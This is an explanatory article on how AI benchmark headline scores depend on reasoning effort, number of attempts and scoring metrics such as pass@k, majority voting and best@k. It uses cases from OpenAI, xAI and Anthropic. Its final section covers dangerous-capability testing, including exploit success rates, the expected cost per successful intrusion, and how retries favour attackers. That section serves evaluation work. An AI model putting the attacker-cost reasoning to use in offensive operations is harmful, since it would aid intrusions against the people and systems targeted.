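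OpenAI now pairs many of its headline scores with a cost. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post for two models released in November 2026, reports that Sol comes within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, "both at max". It also claims that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost.

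The second comparison uses a different effort level for each model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra ran at xhigh and Fable 5.2 at max. Fable 5.2's score also leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. Token prices can't explain much of the twentyfold difference in cost. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the same prices for Fable 5.2. Discounts for cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and stored, may account for some of the difference. The rest must come from the number of tokens, which depends on the effort level. Fable 5.2 would presumably have cost less at a lower setting, but the published comparison doesn't show how much its score would have dropped.

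Artificial Analysis uses each model's highest reasoning setting for its index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol. This rule prevents anyone from choosing a favourable level for one model, but it makes the ranking depend on the top setting each developer offers.

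### How picking the best level inflates a score

When a developer tests several effort levels and reports the highest score, that score is partly luck. Suppose a model is equally good at all five of its effort levels, and a tester runs it once at each level on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The five scores will still differ because of sampling error, and the highest will probably be above the model's true success rate.

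Write μ for the true score and σ for the standard error of each measured score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of k scores is

E[max] = μ + c_k · σ.

Here c_k is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five draws it is 1.163. If the model has a 50% chance at every task, σ is 5.3 points, so the best of the five scores lies on average 1.163 × 5.3 = 6.2 points above the truth. With five attempts per task at every level, σ falls to 2.4 points and the overstatement to 2.8. The effect is already noticeable with two levels:

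| Levels tried | c_k | Overstatement, one attempt per task | Overstatement, five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 0.846 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 1.029 | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 1.163 | 6.2 points | 2.8 points |

Noise is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of solving every task. If the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average variance per attempt falls from 1/4 to 1/6, and the overstatement with five effort levels is 5.0 points for one attempt per task and 2.3 points for five attempts. Errors that all levels share don't add to the overstatement. For example, an unusually easy set of tasks raises all five scores together and doesn't affect which is highest.

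The overstatement also shrinks when the levels' true scores differ, because the best level then usually scores highest. With two levels, one attempt per task and a true difference of 10 points, the higher score overstates the better level's true score by about 0.3 points on average, compared with 3.0 if the levels are equally good. The problem is therefore greatest where a curve has flattened, which is also where a tester has least reason to prefer one level over another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench at high than at xhigh, and a headline score taken from high would probably be partly luck.

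A developer that picks the best effort level for each benchmark has an advantage over a competitor that fixed one level beforehand, even if both report every number accurately. Adding more benchmarks doesn't remove this advantage. Sampling error raises some scores and lowers others, so much of it cancels in an average over twenty benchmarks, but picking the best level pushes every score upward.

Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench at high effort, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose that effort level before or after seeing the scores. Picking the best result from five equally good levels would overstate a score near 88% over 445 attempts by about 1.8 points on average. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8, which also ran at high, by 5.3 points, so selection alone would be unlikely to explain the lead.

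A tester can remove the bias by choosing the level from one set of runs and measuring its score with new ones, because the luck that raised the chosen level's score doesn't carry over to new attempts. In the single-attempt example, this takes 89 attempts on top of the 445 already made. Announcing the level in advance requires no extra attempts, but the tester may miss the best level.

### OpenAI's o3, from preview to release

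In December 2024, OpenAI presented scores for a preview of o3, a reasoning model it released four months later. One benchmark was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles on coloured grids in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 semi-private tasks, the preview scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used about 172 times as much computation.

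The first configuration drew 6 samples per task and the second drew 1,024. Dividing the published token totals, 33.5 million and 5.7 billion, by the total number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The extra computation therefore went into drawing more samples, with no sign of longer reasoning in each. Today's effort settings work differently, so a report would now have to state the number of samples as a separate condition.

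At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize later applied, the two runs cost $2,680 and $456,000. Only the cheaper run met the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit. After this test, ARC Prize required performance reports to include efficiency, using cost as a first measure. Its spending limit also offers a way to choose a headline result without relying on effort labels, because the tester sets the budget and the developer decides how to use it.

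OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores on the same set as 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers, or about 30, were correct. The score at high effort is about 30% if the 63 missing answers count as wrong, as the seven missing answers at medium did, and about 93% if they all count as right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. It had also found that the tasks returned first were more often correct, so the 82% would have overstated the model's accuracy.

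Lower computation may explain part of the drop from 87.5% to 53%, since OpenAI indicated that the preview's level of computation was not available in the released product. But OpenAI also confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, but said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. Nobody ran the preview and the released model under the same conditions, so the published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

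The same thing happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a December livestream that o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", when every other model was below 2%. In April, the research institute Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released model. Chen had stated the condition with the number, and OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, but people remembered the higher figure.

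A gap of 15 points is too large for sampling error alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computation. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. On Epoch's test, the smaller models o4-mini and o3-mini at high effort did better than o3, which readers relying on the December headline would not have expected.

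Epoch AI now names a model's effort levels separately, such as GPT-5.2 at medium, high and xhigh. However, neither o3 figure is directly comparable with current FrontierMath scores, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026.

### The maximum or the default

The best argument for making the maximum-effort score the headline is that expensive abilities soon become cheap. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis index as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, in September. Sol cost $1.01 per task and Astra cost $6.24. Someone planning for next year would have learned more from Astra's score at its highest setting than from its score at a cheaper one. The maximum-effort score is also the natural choice for judging how dangerous a model is.

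As the o3 preview shows, a headline score may come from a configuration that customers can't buy, which makes it of little use for judging the product. Limiting the headline to settings customers can buy would fix that, although they could still mistake the result for everyday performance.

A score at the top effort setting is better evidence of a lower bound on a model's ability than of an upper bound, because other test conditions also affect the result. On a hiring test for engineers, Anthropic let Opus 4.5 explore several solutions in parallel and pick the best. The Decoder notes that the model needed this to beat the best human candidate and only tied without it. Limits in the harness also matter. Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly exceeded the old one.

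The argument for headlining the default setting is that many customers never change it, and paying for the maximum on routine work would waste their money. According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. Scores for Fable 5.2 at max therefore come from a more powerful model and a higher setting than Anthropic advises for most work. ARC Prize found that o3 at high effort often used more tokens to reach the same answers on easy tasks, and concluded that medium might be the better default for users who care about cost.

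But the default effort level is a business decision, and the developer can change it at any time. If launch tables always showed scores at the default, developers would have a reason to raise it, and customers who never change the setting would pay more. The default may also differ between a chat app and the API, so one score may not represent what all users get. And people with difficult tasks, who have the most to gain from a new model, are the most likely to turn the setting up.

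These objections to the default matter less to a buyer if the developer names the effort level and gives the cost. A customer who pays for medium effort needs the score at medium, whatever the company's reasons for choosing that level. Researchers who track the limits of the technology need the score at maximum effort. A developer that has already tested every level for a cost plot can report both scores without running another test.

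## How many attempts a score allows

A tester who has fixed the effort level and run a model five times on every task still has to turn five results per task into one score. Several methods do this, but they measure different things and differ mainly in who or what picks the attempt that counts.

| Metric | What it measures | Who or what picks |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks | nobody |
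| mean@k | the average result of k attempts per task, an estimate of pass@1 | nobody |
| pass@k | the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds | the answer key |
| best@k | the highest of k scores on each task, averaged over tasks | the answer key |
| pass^k | the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed | nobody, since every attempt counts |
| majority vote (cons@k) | the share of tasks on which the most frequent of k answers is right | the model, through its own answers |
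| one solution selected from k | the share of tasks on which the selected solution succeeds | a visible test, a scoring model or both |

The answer key is what the grader checks an answer against, such as the correct number in a mathematics problem or a set of hidden tests for a program. Best@k is the counterpart of pass@k for tasks that allow partial credit.

Anthropic's standard for Mythos 5 is a score "averaged over 5 trials". This is mean@5, which estimates pass@1, not pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five tries succeeds. Anthropic made four attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, RiemannBench, and ten on another, USAMO 2026. It averaged the results both times, so the difference in attempt counts affects only the noise in the scores. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, a second model graded each report five times and Anthropic averaged the grades. This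 evens out inconsistent grading but doesn't measure how much the reports vary from run to run.

One set of attempts can produce both kinds of score. Epoch AI uses four runs of each model on DeepSWE, the set of long programming tasks, and charts pass@1 as the share of all scored attempts that pass. It keeps pass@4 as a separate figure. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. An attempt counts as a failure if the model runs out of time or fills its context window, but it is excluded from the calculation if the provider's service breaks down.

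### From one task to a whole benchmark

Suppose a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and no attempt influences another. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance that all k succeed is p^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives three example problems that one version of the model solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% on the first problem, 84% on the second and 5% on the third. With a hundred attempts, the chance on the third rises to 39%. If these three problems were the whole benchmark, the model would score 36% with one attempt per problem (pass@1), 63% with ten (pass@10) and 80% with a hundred (pass@100).

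Pass@k for a benchmark is the average of the per-task values:

pass@k = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

A benchmark's average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass@10, because pass@10 also depends on how success rates vary across tasks. For the three Codex problems, putting the average into the one-task formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.358)^10, or about 99%, far above the correct 63%.

Two invented models, both with a pass@1 of 30%, show how much this matters. Model A has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while model B always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The table also includes model C, which has a 37.5% chance on four fifths of the tasks and no chance on the others.

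| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass^5 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 83% | 97% | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| C | 30% | 72% | 79% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

More attempts help model A on every task but don't help model B, which already solves every task it can on the first attempt. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so concentrating the same average success on fewer tasks lowers pass@k. The curve p^k gets steeper, so the same concentration raises pass^k. Any model with a pass@1 of 30% has a pass@10 between 30% (model B) and 97% (model A).

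Real models fall between these extremes, sometimes close to model B. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-J, an early open model, on HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming problems. It scored 11.6% at pass@1 and 27.7% at pass@100. If it had had an 11.6% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have scored almost 100% at pass@100, so its chance must have been close to zero on most of the problems.

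An online explainer, *pass@k*, interprets a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 80% as meaning that a model knows how to solve the task but can't do it reliably. That is true of Model C on four fifths of its tasks, but it can't do the remaining fifth at all. The interpretation also assumes that a lucky guess is unlikely. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%, so pass@k is a weak measure of ability on benchmarks of that kind.

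### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and check whether any succeeded. This gives only a 0 or a 1 for each task, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n larger than k, and counted the number of successes, c. Their estimate for the task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no success. With ten attempts, three successes and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible draws contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%.

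Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate, here 3/10, into the one-task formula gives an estimate that is biased downward. The result, 1 − 0.7^5 = 83.2%, assumes that the five attempts are drawn with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

Suppose the true chance of success in this example is 30%, which makes the true pass@5 83.2%. Over repeated tests of ten attempts each, the estimator of Chen and colleagues would average 83.2%, but the shortcut would average 76.0%. In a test with exactly three successes, the shortcut happens to give the true value and the better estimator gives a higher one. An unbiased estimator can be wrong in any one test, but its errors cancel over many tasks, while the shortcut's average remains too low.

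For k = 1 the estimator reduces to c/n, the plain success rate, so pass@1 from 200 attempts equals mean@200. The number of attempts behind a pass@1 score varies a lot. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a benchmark of Python problems, cites StarCoder's developers, who drew 200 samples per problem from open-source models and 20 from models available only through an API. On a problem with a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 samples and 11.2 with 20. A report therefore needs to state both k, which defines the quantity being estimated, and n, which determines the noise in the estimate.

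Some researchers have misapplied the formula by counting the test cases for one submitted program as separate attempts, a practice that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises. A program that passes seven of its ten tests is one failed attempt, but with n = 10, c = 7 and k = 5 the formula gives 100%, because only three tests failed and any five must therefore include a pass.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A higher temperature makes sampling more random and the programs more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. So a model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may come from different temperatures.

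### Choosing an answer without the key

Pass@k gives credit for a correct attempt even if a user could not have recognised it as correct. Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle that knows the tests in advance choose among the attempts. In their results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, a single attempt solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems. With a hundred attempts per problem and the tests available for choosing, the figure was 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it was 44.5%. Choosing by probability therefore added 6.8 points to the single-attempt score, compared with 39.8 points when choosing with the tests.

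Majority voting is another way to choose an answer without the key. It works when answers are short enough to match exactly, such as the whole numbers in AIME problems, but it's much less useful for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. If a model always gives either the right answer to a question or one particular wrong one, and it's right 60% of the time, a vote among five answers is right 68% of the time and a vote among 65 about 95%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and about 5%. Voting helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one and hurts on the others. As the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right.

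OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. It reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 samples. The main chart shows pass@1 as solid bars and the majority vote as a shaded extension, and an appendix lists both scores separately.

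The post opens by claiming that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on this exam. Further down, OpenAI ties that placing to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached with 1,000 samples. With one sample, it averaged 11.1. The opening doesn't give the number of samples, so a reader who stopped there could assume that o1 earned the placing with a single attempt.

Voting added much less on other tests. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3% with a single sample and 78.0% with a vote. On the biology questions within it, o1 scored slightly lower with a vote (68.4%) than with a single sample (69.2%). That difference is small enough to be noise, but the gain from voting varies too much between tests for a reader to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

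The clearest measurement of a selector's value in the same post comes from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. OpenAI entered a model based on o1 with further training in programming. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many more candidates and chose which to submit using the contest's public test cases, further tests that the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, but would have averaged 156 if it had chosen its 50 submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. In that last case the contest's grader picked out the best submissions, much as the answer key picks out correct answers in pass@k. No human contestant had 10,000 submissions, so only the 213 is comparable with the other entrants' scores.

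### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI and OpenAI argued in public over a chart that mixed a score from a vote among several answers with scores from single attempts. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) presented Grok 3 as the company's most advanced model. A chart on xAI's blog showed two versions of it beating o3-mini at high effort, then OpenAI's best available model, on AIME 2025. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) reports that OpenAI employees quickly pointed out that the chart left out o3-mini's score from a vote among 64 answers.

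Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures:

| Model | Single attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6 | not in the chart |

On single attempts, o3-mini scores higher than both Grok models. The Grok models lead only if their voted scores are compared with o3-mini's single-attempt score. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models, with the mini version 4.7 points ahead on single attempts and 2.5 points behind after voting.

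Igor Babuschkin of xAI rejected the criticism. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading?* quotes his reply: "We just used the same method you guys used". He had a point about the chart's style, since OpenAI had drawn o1's voted scores as shaded extensions five months earlier. The same article mentions that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though they compared its own models. OpenAI's appendix also gives both single-attempt and voted scores on AIME for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1, so readers can compare the three under equal conditions. xAI's chart gave no voted score for o3-mini, and readers couldn't work one out. Adding o1's nine-point gain to o3-mini's 86.6 would be a guess, because the effect of voting depends on which wrong answers a model repeats.

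Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* stated the attempt counts next to the scores. It reports that o4-mini with access to a Python interpreter scored 99.5% at pass@1 on AIME 2025 and 100% with a vote among eight attempts, so voting could add at most half a percentage point. It also warns against comparing these results with those of models without tools.

### Anthropic's "high compute" scores

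In 2025, Anthropic published "high compute" scores for SWE-bench Verified alongside its ordinary ones. The extra computation went into sampling several solutions to each task and choosing one, although the name suggests a higher effort level. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented the new model as the best on the benchmark. The caption of the accompanying chart referred readers to an appendix for the scaffolding, the software around the model.

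For a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two kinds of score differed by about five points. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), a page from a company that sells a coding agent, lists Anthropic's results for the model as 77.2% in the ordinary configuration and 82.0% with parallel compute. In its own tests of Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks, Verdent measured 76.1% at pass@1 and 81.2% at pass@3. The two higher figures are close but measure different things. Verdent counted a task as solved if the hidden tests accepted any of three solutions. A system that selects among parallel attempts has to choose one before the hidden tests run, and it can discard a correct solution.

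The coding-tool company Trae describes one way to make such a selection on the same benchmark. Three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, write candidate repairs, because different models tend to produce more varied ones. A second agent picks relevant regression tests from the project's existing code and discards candidates that fail them. A selector then chooses from the remaining candidates. The benchmark's rules forbid using its hidden tests, and this process does not use them.

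A score obtained by sampling several answers and submitting the one a selector picks is still valid as a single-submission result. It is the pass@1 of the whole system, including the sampling and the selector, and a buyer who can build or buy that system will get roughly that performance. The score overstates what one ordinary call to the model delivers, so it is best compared with scores from other systems that use as much compute per task.

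A single attempt can also involve several copies of a model working together. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a lead agent that could delegate work to other agents. Each configuration submits one answer, so the grader counts one attempt for each, but the second can run many searches in parallel. Anthropic labels the two configurations in its summary table.

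### Best runs and episodes on long tasks

"Solved" is not a useful category for tasks that take many hours and earn partial credit. FrontierSWE is a benchmark of very long engineering projects, such as optimising a compiler or building a database server. The version in Anthropic's system card had 17 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each and ranked models by both mean@5 and best@5. Anthropic gives only the mean@5 results, which are 2.12 for Fable 5, 3.26 for Opus 4.8 and 3.94 for GPT-5.5. The best model has the lowest number, so these are probably average ranks, which don't measure how much of the work each model completed.

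Scores on the current version are easier to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the benchmark has 34 tasks, each scored from 0 to 100%, and each model still gets five runs per task. The headline score is the mean of the five runs, and the leaderboard also shows the best and worst.

Best@5 favours models whose scores vary widely between runs. The highest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose one model scores 60 on every run of a task, while another averages 55 with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The second model's expected best@5 is 66.6, higher than the first model's 60, even though its average score is lower. The expected lowest of its five scores is 43.4. Reporting 66.6 as best@5 is accurate, but repeating it as simply the model's score is misleading.

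On some long tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model had more tries or more time. ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, and the agent has to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden tests "across 1–5 episodes", each with a context budget of up to a million tokens. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a second episode continues from the first one's code or starts again.

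If the episodes continue one another, the 93% comes from a single attempt of five episodes, with a budget of up to five million tokens. If each episode starts from nothing, the 93% is presumably the best of five attempts. The range is not a margin of error in either case, although it looks like one.

Opus 4.8 has a range of 79–88% on the same 166 tasks. If the low end of each range is the score for one episode and the high end is the score for five, Mythos 5 leads by five points in both cases. Comparing one model's low end with the other's high end would put Mythos 5 either 14 points ahead or 4 points behind. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had five agents work on each task as a team, with a million tokens each, and their final score was 7.9 points higher than a single agent's. That is close to the nine-point width of Mythos 5's range, which is consistent with much of the gain coming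 from the larger total budget.

### Cheap retries and unattended work

Pass@k describes real use when users can easily retry and have a reliable way to tell success from failure. Programming with a good set of tests often meets both conditions. Chen and colleagues justify repeated sampling on the ground that real programming involves several approaches and repairs, and Verdent argues that pass@3 is closer to how developers work, since they try something, undo it when it fails and try again. The value of k should then match the number of attempts users will tolerate. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) stops at five, arguing that developers mainly use the top five outputs. In that case developers check the outputs themselves, and pass@5 doesn't count the time they spend reading five programs.

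The number of attempts a user makes depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a user allows up to ten attempts per task and stops at the first success. With model A, which has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, the user makes 3.2 attempts per task on average. With model B, which always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the average is 7.3, because the user makes all ten attempts on every task that B can't solve.

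A weak check lowers the success rate quickly. If the check accepts every correct solution but also one wrong solution in ten, and the user again allows model A ten attempts and takes the first that passes, the user ends up with a correct solution 80% of the time and a wrong one that passed the check 19% of the time. The same model's pass@10 is 97%. Chen and colleagues mention a common case with no automatic check, an autocomplete tool that has to show the user one suggestion and has no tests to choose it with. Retrying also doesn't help when the first attempt has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

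A low price can make a model worth retrying even when it isn't the most reliable. In a comparison of software-engineering agents by Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks to the required standard, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one. Snorkel AI broke the tie by pass@3, which put Fable 5 first, and Fable 5 also had the highest pass^3. But its output tokens cost $2.98 per task on average, against $0.99 for Sol, so three attempts with Sol would have about the same output cost as one with Fable 5. For a user who can reliably tell whether an attempt succeeded, the relevant comparison would therefore be Sol's pass@3 with Fable 5's pass@1.

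Some leaderboards use as their main measure whether any of several attempts succeeds. CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026) ranks agents by pass@3 on 151 tasks and lists pass^3 and the success rate per attempt in neighbouring columns. The ranking suits readers who can retry failed tasks, while others can use the neighbouring columns.

Unattended work requires every run to succeed. If an agent reconciles a company's accounts each night without review, a single failure may cause harm. An agent that succeeds on 99% of nights has only a 37% chance of succeeding on 100 nights in a row. To have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, it needs a success rate of about 99% per run. A pass@1 of 90% corresponds to only a 35% chance of ten successes in a row if the model is equally reliable on every task.

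Pass^k fits this case because the agent repeats one task. If an agent instead does ten different tasks, drawn at random from work like the benchmark's, the chance that all ten succeed is pass@1 raised to the tenth power, regardless of how its successes are distributed across tasks. Model B has a pass^10 of 30% because it never fails at the tasks it can do, but its chance of completing ten random tasks without a failure is about six in a million, the same as model A's. Model B is perfectly reliable for an employer who gives it only the jobs it has already shown it can do, but it fails at most jobs if it is given whatever comes in.

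## Attempt counts in tests of dangerous capability

An agent that reconciles a company's accounts has to succeed every night, but an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 2% of its attempts. That rate is too low for routine work, yet an attacker who runs the model 100 times has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. A low pass@1 on a test of dangerous skills therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. The risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker could make and what happens after a failure.

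### The price of a success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article from a company that tests models for offensive computer security skills, proposes reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. Testers divide the total cost of all runs by the number of successful runs, which is the same as

expected cost per success = average cost per run / success rate.

The article gives two results for a leading model on Irregular's own challenges:

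| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Irregular argues that testers should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many attackers could afford these sums. The challenge with the higher success rate also costs more to solve, so success rates alone don't show which challenge is cheaper.

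The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker pays more. At a success rate of 1.7%, the first success takes 59 attempts on average, but there is about a 36% chance that the first 59 attempts all fail. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs to budget for 175 attempts, or about $670.

The estimate also depends on how accurately the success rate was measured, and Irregular doesn't give the number of runs for either challenge. One success in 24 runs would produce a rate of about 4.16%. If that was the result, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.7% to 20%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $200 to more than $5,000.

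Failed runs account for most of the cost. On the network challenge, a successful run cost only $7.15 on average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run can continue to the limit of 1,000 steps. An attacker who gave up on hopeless runs earlier would pay less. For example, if every successful run cost at most $15, stopping all runs at $15 would reduce the expected cost to $360 or less.

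*When Success Rates Mislead* also describes the attackers this measure suits, who have many possible targets and don't care which one they hit. A failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, and they face few consequences because defenders struggle to trace attacks or distinguish them from harmless traffic. Other attackers are skilled groups, often backed by a state, that want to enter one particular system. A failure may alert the defenders, cause a political incident or permanently close the route. For these groups, Irregular considers the chance of success within a few attempts more important than the cost.

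A simple model connects the two cases. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt puts an end to the whole campaign. With unlimited money, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d).

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5% and failures have no consequences, the attacker always succeeds eventually. If one failure in ten ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of success is 34%. If every failure ends it, the chance is 5%. The right number of attempts for a test therefore depends as much on the defenders as on the model.

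Retries help only if the model has some chance of succeeding on the target, so Irregular takes zero successes to mean that the target is probably beyond the model's ability. But it asks testers to state how much they spent before giving up, because a failure after $10,000 of computation is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure after $2.

Some researchers limit spending instead of the number of attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges (security exercises in which the solver must extract a hidden piece of text). DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, at an average of $1.16 per solved challenge. An average can hide a few very expensive challenges among many cheap ones, and the expensive ones may be those that matter for security. Irregular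 avoids this by calculating the cost of each challenge separately. It also recommends publishing token counts, since prices fall and a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

### From one attempt to sixteen

Developers usually run tests of dangerous capability with the deployment filters off, but they differ in how they count attempts.

Anthropic makes one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym. The model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 on 78.1%, and Mythos Preview on 83.1%. Claude Mythos Preview is an earlier model released only to selected partners. Because there are so many tasks, each score has a margin of error of only about two points, so Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, while its lead over Mythos Preview could easily be luck. But one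 attempt per task doesn't measure how many of its 244 failed tasks Mythos 5 would have solved on a second try. Its pass@10, the share of tasks it would solve at least once in ten attempts, could be anything from 84% to nearly 100%.

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser gives the model five attempts at each of 50 groups of known crashes. In each attempt, the model starts from one group and tries to develop a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of the software. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%) and Opus 4.8 in 22 (8.8%). Those 22 successes could come from anywhere between 5 and 22 groups, so Opus 4.8 solved between 10% and 44% of the groups at least once. An attacker would want to know the share of groups solved, but Anthropic gives only the share of attempts that succeeded.

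For ExploitBench, Anthropic publishes both kinds of figure. The benchmark has 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 16 "capability flags" that mark progress from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker likes. One figure is the average number of flags per attempt. The other pools three randomly chosen attempts per flaw and gives credit for every flag that any of them reached. Dividing the first figure by 16 puts the two on the same scale:

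| Model | Average flags per attempt | As a share of 16 | Pooled over three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.75 | 67% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | 9.90 | 62% | 69% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.44 | 28% | 34% |

Pooling raises the scores by 5 to 11 points. Retries may not explain the whole increase. Under ExploitBench's intended scoring, a model that achieves full code execution gets credit for all 16 flags, and Anthropic doesn't state whether its percentages follow this rule. Drawing three attempts for every model is sensible because Anthropic made five attempts per flaw with some models and three with others.

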